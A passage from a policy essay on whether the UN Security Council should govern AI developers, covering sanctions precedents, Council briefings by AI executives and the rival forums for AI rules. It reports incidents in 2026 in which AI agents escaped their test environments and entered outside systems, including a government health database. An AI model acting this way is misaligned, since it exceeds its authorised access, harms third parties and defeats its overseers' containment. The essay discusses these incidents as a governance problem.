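The Council found an ingenious way to give the guidelines some force through its own sanctions committee. It only "supports" the guidelines and "calls upon" states to urge companies to follow them, but in paragraph 9 it "decides" that the committee should consider a company's due diligence when choosing whether to list it for supporting armed groups through illicit trade. This needed no national legislation because the Council was instructing its own committee. Lezhnev (2010), in *U.N. Throws Weight Behind Effort to Curb Conflict Minerals*,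 a post for the campaign group Enough Project, expected the UN to sanction companies that ignored the guidelines for a year.

That was optimistic, because paragraph 9 applies to companies that support armed groups through illicit trade, and a manufacturer that carelessly bought metal from a smelter on another continent had much less to fear. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Chair*, the UN's experts were still asking companies that had not committed to the guidelines to do so. They also encouraged buyers to stay in the region while carrying out their checks. A company can easily meet a due-diligence standard by leaving, and the miners then lose their income.

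The best long-run evidence comes from a related American rule. Since 2012, the US securities regulator has required certain companies to report on their use of four minerals mined in the Congo. The law behind the rule predates resolution 1952 by four months, so the rule's effects can't be attributed to the Council. Companies responded with supplier surveys, audits of smelters and schemes to trace minerals, but an estimated 62% of those reporting in 2023 could not say for certain whether their minerals came from the Congo or its neighbours, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no evidence that the rule had achieved its aim of reducing violence in the Congo. In some areas the rule was associated with a spread of violence.

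### Courts and missing monitors

The Council's practice of listing people and companies without a hearing has led to successful challenges in European courts. In 2001 its committee on al-Qaida and the Taliban listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets. In its 2008 Kadi judgment, the EU Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. The Court held that the EU's own laws must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, but it did not claim any power over the Council's resolution. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and froze his assets again. In 2013 the Court ruled against that freeze too, saying that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a solid basis in fact.

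The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2016 in Al-Dulimi, where one of the applicants was a company. Montana Management, registered in Panama, was on the Council's Iraq sanctions list, and Switzerland had moved to confiscate its assets. The Swiss courts refused to examine whether the listing was justified. The European court ruled that this had denied Montana and its managing director a fair hearing, and that Swiss judges should at least have made sure the listing was not arbitrary. A large AI developer, with more money for litigation, could presumably bring the same kind of case in any European country that froze its accounts.

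Defenders of sanctions lists can answer that the Council has shown how to fix this. In 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, who independently reviews requests for removal from the al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee decides to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council. Kadi came off the UN list in 2012 after such a review.

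But the Ombudsperson deals only with that list. A company on the North Korea list, such as Huaxin, has to apply for removal through a government or through the Focal Point for Delisting, an office in the UN Secretariat that cannot override the committee. The Council could give any AI sanctions list an Ombudsperson from the start, but its reluctance to do so for its other lists suggests it would need some persuading.

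The other weakness is in how sanctions are monitored. Listings depend on evidence, and for North Korea much of it came from an expert panel whose mandate the Council had to keep renewing. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel ceased to exist a month later, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024). Russia could not have ended the sanctions themselves this way, because they have no end date and need no renewal.

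Japan, South Korea and the United States announced a replacement in October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which works outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Willing governments can therefore keep collecting evidence without the Council. However, the team does not represent the UN, and Russia and China can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel on which both had a seat.

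### What listing an AI developer would involve

The existing sanctions lists could already reach some AI companies. The North Korea criteria do not depend on the technology, so a firm that sold a North Korean missile institute access to its models would qualify for listing. The most likely targets are small resellers and brokers, which resemble the shipping companies listed in 2018.

Listing a frontier AI developer because its models are dangerous would be far harder. The Council would need to create a sanctions regime for AI and agree on criteria. A proposal to list the developer would then go to a committee that includes the United States and China, and either could block it by objecting, without casting a public veto. China did accept the listing of five shipping companies on its own territory, after the United States had dropped six companies from its proposal. But the five were not national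 champions, and Huaxin and one other gave the same address, Room 2105 in a Hong Kong office building. Neither government is likely to accept as readily the listing of a company whose models its own ministries and armed forces may use.

A freeze would also affect the company's customers. It forbids people to make funds available to the listed company, so every business that paid for a subscription would break the law, as would the suppliers that rent it computers. A hospital or tax office that had built its systems on the company's models would have to replace them or apply for an exemption. The North Korea committee can grant exemptions case by case, but fifteen governments working by consensus could not handle requests from thousands of customers.

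A freeze is also a poor way to improve a company's conduct. It can stop a coal shipment, but it does not require a developer to test a model before release or guard it against theft, unless the committee makes those steps a condition for coming off the list. If the developer has already released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, freezing its bank accounts has no effect on the copies.

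The Council could also take the narrower step of targeting an asset instead of a whole company. In 2018 the committee dealt with the ship Asia Bridge 1 separately from Huaxin, the company that managed it. States had to close their ports to the ship and remove it from their registers, regardless of whether Huaxin's money was frozen. An AI regime could similarly target a single model or data centre and leave the rest of the developer's business alone, though only the state where the data centre is located could shut it down.

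The Congo method suits a large developer better than an asset freeze does. AI companies have investors and reputations to protect, as the banks and mining houses did in 2002, and a panel could publish a standard and name the companies that ignored it without cutting off any customers. The American experience with minerals is a reason to base that standard on results, such as whether outsiders can still get a model to help with a cyberattack, as well as on audits and published policies. The panel would still need the Council's authorization, and the United States and China would have another chance to close it down at each renewal.

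## The case for hearing companies in the chamber: AI executives before the Council

A panel that publicly names careless AI developers must first find out what they did, and the companies hold most of that information. Some people therefore think the Council should start by listening to the companies. An invitation to speak cannot be vetoed, and it does not require a finding of a threat to the peace or a new national law. Company representatives briefed the Council on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026, so there is some evidence of what such briefings achieve.

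### What developers know and governments don't

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument to the Council in July 2023. He said that private companies had the computers, data and money to build advanced AI systems, while there were no standards or even best practices for testing them. He concluded that companies "enjoy an information advantage when dealing with Governments", according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

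At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. An inspector can weigh the uranium at a plant without the owner's help, but reconstructing what an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps on its own) did during a test depends largely on logs that the developer keeps.

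Governments also can't tell how much they are missing. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, made this point in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article about the Council's most recent meeting with AI executives. He could list only the incidents that someone had reported to his government, and he thought it would be naive to suppose there were no others.

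Supporters of briefings hope that Council members will learn enough to make better decisions, or that a company will behave better after its chief executive has made promises in public. Several firms changed their practices after the Congo panel named them, which gives some support to the second hope. But that panel published its own findings, whereas an executive who briefs the Council decides what to tell it.

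### The first three meetings

Britain convened the July 2023 meeting, the Council's first formal one on AI. Clark mainly argued that governments should not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". He asked them to build their own expertise and invest in ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, misuse and safety flaws. He argued that people in critical jobs go through rigorous evaluation, so AI systems that do similar work should too. He warned that without reliable tests, the companies might shape the rules meant to control them.

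The other briefer was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who spoke mostly about beneficial uses of AI. He wanted it to help identify disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks instead of attacking them.

Clark used the Council mainly as an audience. His examples of progress were the European Union's planned AI rules, China's new rules on generative AI, an American risk management framework and a forthcoming summit in Britain, none of which needed a Council decision.

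The UN did build up some expertise after 2023, but through the General Assembly. At the July meeting Guterres announced an advisory board on AI. Its work fed into the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, and in August 2025 the Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI. This can't be credited to Clark's briefing, because Guterres announced the board before Clark spoke.

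The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked governments to help create a free, open AI model, trained in data centres around the world on material from every culture. He also asked them to align their regulations so that nothing hindered the development of open-source models. Meta was the best-known American company giving such models away, and LeCun told the Council that people had downloaded its Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023.

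LeCun told the Council that current AI systems "cannot really reason or plan" and that there was no evidence they posed an existential risk. He expected systems that surpass human intelligence to arrive over the next decade or two and to remain under human control. Twenty-one months later, the Council met because AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. A government that had relied on his briefing alone would have been badly prepared for this.

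Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke after LeCun. She asked for much more public investment and for an international research institute that would also set norms for responsible development. She said that the scale of several risks was still poorly understood, which was a better guide than LeCun's confidence. Neither of them gave members a way to check what a particular company was doing.

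South Korea chose AI for its main event as Council president in September 2025. By then members had also held two informal Arria-formula meetings on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The first, in December 2023, covered disinformation and hate speech, and the second, in April 2025, covered safe and trustworthy AI. Neither of the two outside experts at the September debate worked for an AI company.

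One of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who is among the most prominent researchers in the field, asked that governments have "substantial visibility and control" over advances in AI, so that companies would not make the most important decisions in private. The UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the debate, also includes his call for verification technology, in software or hardware, that would let countries that don't trust each other check whether the others were keeping an agreement. He supported international "red lines" against unacceptable risks too.

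Yejin Choi of Stanford was more concerned about access. She asked governments to pay for research into smaller models, shared computing and data in many languages, because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems.

Bengio asked for visibility, which was central to the problem Clark had described two years earlier, but no company representative was there to say which records governments could see. On 31 December 2025, four of the Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and international security, though this was not an act of the Council itself. Slovenia initiated the statement, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

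### September 2026: what the briefers asked for

On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered external computer systems without permission. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

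Barrot later wrote that he had decided to "convoquer" the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The French verb can mean "summon", but legally this was an invitation, and they could have declined. Sam Altman of OpenAI came in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models, and OpenAI's agents had attacked its systems. Bengio also returned, now as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel.

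Altman asked for international AI standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). These requests directly address the shortage of information. The Council could fairly easily turn them into a state-mediated obligation by ordering every state to make developers on its territory report serious incidents. If reporting stays voluntary, each company decides what counts as an incident and how much to disclose.

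Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reported that he considered the risks serious enough for the Council and did not want them left to economic and technology ministries alone. Governments that distrust each other are more likely to accept a narrow agreement, and few would defend bioterrorism. But resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use. A new ban would add the most if it also required developers to test whether their models can help make these weapons and to block that ability.

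Amodei had asked for much more at home. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The difference may simply reflect what each body can do. A national government can stop a company on its territory from releasing a model, while the Council would have to tell that government to do it. Still, Amodei's support for a strong rule at home and a much narrower one at the Council does not commit his company to the strong rule everywhere.

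Delangue mainly argued that open-source AI helps defenders. He described how it had helped his staff fight off the July attack (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He also argued that closed models had failed to defend Hugging Face and that the danger was "asymmetry" (Goodtech, 2026, *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »*). By this he presumably meant the gap between those who control the strongest models and those who have to defend themselves against them.

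Two months before the meeting, he had made a more practical request, asking OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for the trail its agents had left, so that people could study what had really happened (Pérez, 2026, *El CEO de HuggingFace pide «transparencia radical» a OpenAI*). Of all these proposals, this one needs the fewest new rules or institutions, because a company can hand over records of an incident it has already admitted without any state passing a law. The records would also help outside investigators, because a victim can see what the agents did on its systems but not what instructions they had or what they did beforehand in the test environment.

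Bengio went further than the three executives and called for the licensing of frontier AI. Licensing requires a developer to get permission from a public authority before it can go ahead, whereas incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong. Licensing could also conflict with what Delangue wants, because a cautious regulator might refuse to allow the release of the most capable models' weights, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

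The briefers also differed over why companies keep building systems that they themselves describe as dangerous. Bengio rejected the common explanation that no company can risk slowing down while its rivals carry on. "The race is not a law of nature," he told members, but a product of choices that the companies make. He added that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that they could. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes this part of his speech.

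Altman partly agreed. He told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race that kept it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but added that the risks were bigger than any one company.

Bengio is right that a company can delay its own model, and Altman's answer makes it hard for OpenAI to claim otherwise. But Amodei's point still holds, because a delay at one company doesn't oblige its competitors to wait. Together, these points make a case for a rule that covers every developer at once.

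Both executives also left it to their own companies to decide when a delay is necessary. Both companies had already called for a slower pace at the frontier, and both released new models in the week before the meeting, according to ABC News. The releases don't prove that either company broke its word, since both had promised to slow down only if they saw a threat, but that promise is very hard to check from outside.

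### Interested witnesses

The obvious objection to hearing from AI companies is that they have a stake in the outcome. LeCun asked governments not to hinder open-source models while his employer was giving such models away. Delangue praised open AI to the Council, and his company depends on people sharing it. Amodei told members that he believed Anthropic had the best record in the industry for preventing the risks he was describing. Even Bengio, in 2025, told the Council about LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to develop safer AI, and said the world needed many more like it.

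Supporters can reply that diplomats are used to hearing from interested parties, and that these parties want different things. The speakers at the 2026 meeting included the head of OpenAI, the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, and a scientist who said that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. Hearing from them together is better than hearing from one company at a time. But it works only if members know enough to judge between the speakers, who were invited because members lacked that knowledge.

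A second difficulty is that briefers don't have to answer questions. The Council can invite an executive, but it can't put one under oath, demand documents or fine someone for leaving things out. Its meetings aren't designed for questioning either. In 2023 and 2024 the president thanked each briefer and gave the floor to the next speaker. National governments can do better if their laws let them demand a company's records.

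A closed meeting would help somewhat. An informal interactive dialogue, for example, allows a conversation, and an executive may be more candid without cameras. But the public then can't hold the company to anything it said, so the Council would get more information but put less pressure on the company.

All the companies that spoke at the 2023, 2024 and 2026 meetings are American, although Barrot called Hugging Face's platform Franco-American. Anthropic sent two speakers across those meetings, and Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face sent one each. No executive of a Chinese AI company spoke, and neither did anyone from Google. Yi Zeng's briefing was no substitute for hearing from a Chinese developer, because he works for a Chinese research academy.

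Part of the explanation is that advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries. The choice of speakers also depends on who holds the presidency. China could put forward the head of a Chinese developer when its turn comes, and members who welcomed Altman would find it hard to object. Until a member does so, the Council will know much more about American companies than about their Chinese competitors, and any standard it bases on the American companies' evidence will look American.

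Companies also gain publicity from addressing the Security Council. An appearance there makes a chief executive look like a statesman, and warning that a product could endanger humanity also advertises how powerful it is. On the day of the meeting, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it.

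His reply is convincing about the danger, but it is a weaker defence of inviting executives because it relies on evidence the Council could have read without them. Anthropic had already reported the four cases in which its models reached outside systems, and Hugging Face had compiled a timeline of the attack. The UN's scientific panel had published its own account of that attack just as the General Assembly opened. It was Australia's prime minister who disclosed a further incident that day, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

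The 2026 briefings put some promises on the public record and may have made it harder for governments to ignore the subject. Access to what the companies know would be a larger gain, but to get it the Council would need to ask for specific records and have people who can interpret them.

### Making better use of existing tools

*Aware but Unwired*, the New York University study that found the Council had not worked out when AI threatens the peace, came out two weeks before the French meeting. It describes four other gaps. The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries. Its existing bodies struggle to determine who is responsible when AI causes harm. And the Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

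The Center on International Cooperation traces these gaps to a mismatch between the Council and the kind of conflict it now faces. The Council's founders designed it to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct could be traced to them. An AI system may belong to a private company, run on someone else's infrastructure and work in ways that outsiders can't observe. The General Assembly has set up recurring discussions and scientific bodies on AI, but the Council has no systematic way to draw on them.

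The study recommends that the Council adapt what it already has rather than create a new committee on AI, which would require a degree of consensus among the permanent members that doesn't exist. Briefings on AI would become regular, country reports would routinely cover AI risks, and existing expert bodies would do more to monitor violations that involve technology. Members would also clarify how AI relates to Article 39.

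This is politically sensible. In September 2026 members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and the negotiations had reportedly been tense, partly because of new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report of 11 September. If members struggle to agree on a few phrases about terrorists' use of technology, they are unlikely to set up a committee to supervise AI companies.

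Regular briefings would bring speakers back to account for what they said, which hasn't happened at the meetings so far. If LeCun had returned a year after his briefing, members could have asked him about his forecasts. If Altman returned in 2027, they could ask how many incidents OpenAI had reported and how quickly. He could still refuse to answer, but the meeting record would show that he had.

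The gap over responsibility is harder to close this way. The Council's sanctions panels have used registers, bank transfers and interviews to work out who owned a ship or a mine. To find out why an AI agent attacked a company, an expert needs the developer's logs. More frequent speeches to the Council won't provide those logs, so the developer has to cooperate or its host state has to compel it to.

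Six months earlier, Security Council Report had similarly concluded in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose". It recommended a working group, with participants from outside government, to share information and analysis. This could give companies a continuing role without a place in the chamber. It would also give them more influence over the analysis, so independent scientists would need to take part as well. Russia might object to including companies in either the group or the chamber. Its delegate told the September meeting that talks on controlling AI should be intergovernmental, according to the Xinhua journalists Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

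### After the September meeting

Barrot described the September meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible. In a modest institutional step, on 18 November 2026 the Council's new informal group of experts on technology and security held its first meeting. The group could give members some of the regular technical advice they lack, depending on whom it consults.

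On 24 November the Council met again to discuss AI, drones and other technologies in war. Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to keep competition over emerging technologies from destabilising international peace and security. He had said almost the same thing in December 2024, when he called on them to lead by example. Both times he was addressing governments about their own duty.

At each of the Council's first three AI meetings, he had also asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In the week before he spoke in November, around 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on one. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the UN News report on the November meeting, lists both that setback and the new expert group among its key facts, but no Council decision on AI developers.

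## The case for leaving AI companies to national governments or other forums

Some governments are content for the Council to hear from AI developers and do nothing more about them. The United States rejects any global authority over AI, while Singapore and Britain want international rules but have proposed writing them elsewhere. None of the three is asking the Council for an order, but the two positions need different answers. Evidence that AI risks cross borders counts against the American position, whereas Singapore's foreign minister uses it to argue for a treaty.

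### No global authority

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. According to the Center on International Cooperation, he also said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

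At the Council's debate a year earlier, Kratsios had said more bluntly that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The 2026 wording at least leaves room for talks, and two days later the White House announced talks with China.

The American argument is partly about growth. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and would stay ahead. According to ABC News, he refused to stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

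The case also rests on an unusual idea of sovereignty. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, told a summit in Washington that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" some countries want, by which he meant building and controlling every layer of the technology at home. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he defined innovation sovereignty as being able to contribute to future breakthroughs, which countries would achieve through partnerships among free-market economies. On this view, a country protects its independence by taking part in the industry, and global rules that slowed the industry down would leave the country weaker. This is a reasonable answer to a country that fears missing out on AI, but it offers much less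 to one whose computers have been hacked by someone else's AI system.

Russia also wants controls to stay national, though it seems to worry less about slowing companies down than about other governments writing the rules. According to Shang and Tan, its deputy ambassador told the September meeting that reducing the risks of AI starts with human control, and that each state should decide on those controls for itself. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that Russia had warned the Council in December 2024 against imposing rules led by the West. Russia does not object to discussing AI at the UN, and in November it asked the General Assembly to affirm the organisation's central role in those discussions.

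### International rules from another body

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty, such as the UN's 1992 climate convention, that sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed commitments for later agreements.

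Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake for the companies. He asked instead for testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards. His two models were the International Telecommunication Union, which deals with telephone and data networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

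The proposal answers the main complaint about resolution 1540, that the Council was legislating for states that had not agreed to the rules. Every government could help write the convention and then decide whether to join. Balakrishnan insisted that all states should have a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money. But a state that dislikes a treaty can stay out. The United States joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the later agreement that set binding targets for rich countries. An AI convention without the United States would not bind the government that regulates OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

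Singapore joined more than 20 other signatories, including the European Union, in a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of global standards for AI. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of the group's work and that governments must make AI companies more transparent.

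The G20 cannot make law, but countries can still act on what it agrees. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders endorsed common rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators wrote those rules into their own regulations without a treaty. However, an established committee of bank supervisors had drafted them, and AI regulators have no committee of comparable age or authority. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, though Singapore does not. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will have to persuade the same American government that spoke against global governance in September.

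The UN's own alternative is a pair of bodies that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The 40-member Scientific Panel assesses the opportunities and risks of AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together for sessions in 2026 and 2027. António Guterres told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the two would give every country a seat at the table. Neither can order a government or a company to do anything. Klare also notes that the Dialogue's opening meeting left out military uses.

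Many governments seem interested in such talks. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but was still in the car.

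### The US-China channel on AI incidents

The White House announced its arrangement with China late on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. It consists of a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what the White House now calls super intelligence, with a meeting due by November.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear from the published terms which incidents would be serious enough for the US-China AI safety channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of the two countries notifying each other about incidents that could affect national security, which suggests a high threshold. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the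 November dialogue in a one-page statement that Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, calls light on details.

Neither account mentions a duty on companies. American officials can therefore tell Beijing only what they already know, which excludes any incident a developer keeps to itself. The channel would be reliable only if each country required developers to report serious incidents to their own government quickly. Sam Altman asked the Council for prompt incident reporting two days before the deal, though not specifically for this purpose.

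Still, the two governments with the most control over frontier AI developers agreed to the arrangement without needing other countries' votes, which they would need in a larger forum. In a crisis that unfolds over a few hours, a call between Washington and Beijing would also be more useful than a meeting of the fifteen-member Security Council.

### Where China and France stand

China's position is closer to Singapore's than to America's. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called on countries to work together and to give equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes this as a call for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. These statements do not commit China to supporting a Council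 order, because a "UN framework" could just as well mean the General Assembly, where many developing countries seek the help with technology that China says it wants them to have.

France rejects the American position outright but has left the choice of forum open. It called the September meeting and argued that dangerous AI was the Council's business. Barrot compared AI with atomic energy and told members that the international community "must now regulate AI". He asked for rules that states would write together within the UN, under a global governance mechanism. That could mean a treaty or a new agency as easily as a Council resolution.

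### The November vote

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes every UN member, voted on where to discuss AI. It approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions.

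The Russian draft resolution affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also covered technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*. Sputnik's Chinese edition reports that the draft included a statement that AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies. That statement is a complaint about who owns AI and places no obligation on AI developers.

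The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that one of the criticisms he had tried to address was that the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

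*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports Chumakov's less flattering explanation that Western countries used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology. He may be partly right, because rich countries often resist commitments to transfer technology. But other countries had doubts too, for other reasons. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funds to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, and Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

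The 57 governments that voted against objected to this text and to the way Russia had brought it forward, not to international rules. Norway voted against it two months after helping to lead the declaration calling for binding oversight. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had told the General Assembly in September that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

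The result counts more against the view that AI will be less divisive outside the Council. Governments could not agree on the draft even though it imposed no obligations and left out military uses. It passed, but it might well have failed in the Council, where the United States or Britain could have vetoed it. However, the Assembly can only recommend such measures to states. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

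### Can the host states manage alone?

The veto gives opponents of a Council rule a strong argument. The United States can pass a law if it wants American developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and it can veto any resolution requiring such tests if it does not. Either way, the Council seems to add nothing, and the same argument applies to China.

The comparison with resolution 1540 supports leaving AI companies to national governments. Strict export law in one country did little to stop Khan's network because its suppliers were spread over several countries. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and a large specialist staff, and the companies that have both are mostly American or Chinese. The US and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most of them without waiting for the other 191 UN member states.

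One reply is that a government may be willing to restrain its companies only if its rival does the same. Trump's remarks about leading China suggest that this is a real obstacle. A Council decision could remove it by binding the United States and China at the same time, but so could an agreement between the two, which would involve fewer negotiating parties. The reply therefore weakens the case for purely national regulation but gives no particular reason to prefer the Council.

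The more serious reply is that countries with no frontier developer can still suffer the consequences. An OpenAI agent, for example, accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Australia can make such an intrusion a crime and set conditions for selling AI products to Australians. But neither power lets it control how OpenAI tests its agents in the United States, and sales conditions do not apply to an agent that enters a system over the internet without permission. Australia also has no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing. Yoshua Bengio warned the Council of this kind of problem, a danger that "none can contain alone".

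Many countries are in a weaker position than Australia. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives.

The Council would give these countries only a limited voice. Under Article 35 of the Charter, any member state can bring a dangerous situation to the Council's attention, and under Article 31 the Council can let a state whose interests are specially affected join the discussion without a vote. Australia could use both, but the United States could still veto the resolution. Australia could vote in the General Assembly, but the outcome would not bind anyone. It could also help write Singapore's convention, which would bind the United States only if the United States joined. So no forum lets a harmed country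 impose a rule on a powerful host state. The Council would make that state explain a refusal in front of the other members, which has some value but might not help the people whose health data was in the database.

### Rules that go out of date

A second argument is that AI changes too quickly for the Council. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes an institution created in 1945 facing technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". A resolution that named a particular safety test could be obsolete within months, and replacing the test would require nine votes and no veto.

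The Council might also be unable to repeal a bad rule. A resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council changes it, and any permanent member can veto the change. If an early AI resolution burdened American developers more than Chinese ones, China would have a strong reason to keep it. An expiry date would prevent this, but the Council would have to negotiate again each time the rule came up for renewal.

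But the Council would not need to write the technical details. Resolution 1540 sets a general duty and relies on control lists that other bodies keep and can update without asking the Council. An AI resolution could similarly require states to make developers test for certain dangers and leave the choice of tests to specialists. A framework convention would have a similar problem, because many governments usually have to ratify an amendment to a treaty. Balakrishnan therefore suggests a separate institution for technical standards.

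This solution is difficult because governments do not agree on who should write the standards. Countries without frontier developers would probably refuse to be bound by AI standards from a group they had not joined, as Pakistan did with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists in 2004. The speed of AI is therefore a good reason to keep technical detail out of a resolution, but a much weaker reason to have no resolution at all.

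### Is lawful business a threat to the peace?

The remaining objection is that regulating AI developers is not the Council's job. Chapter VII exists for threats to the peace, and it seems odd to put the sale of legal software to hospitals, banks, schools and governments in the same category as an invasion.

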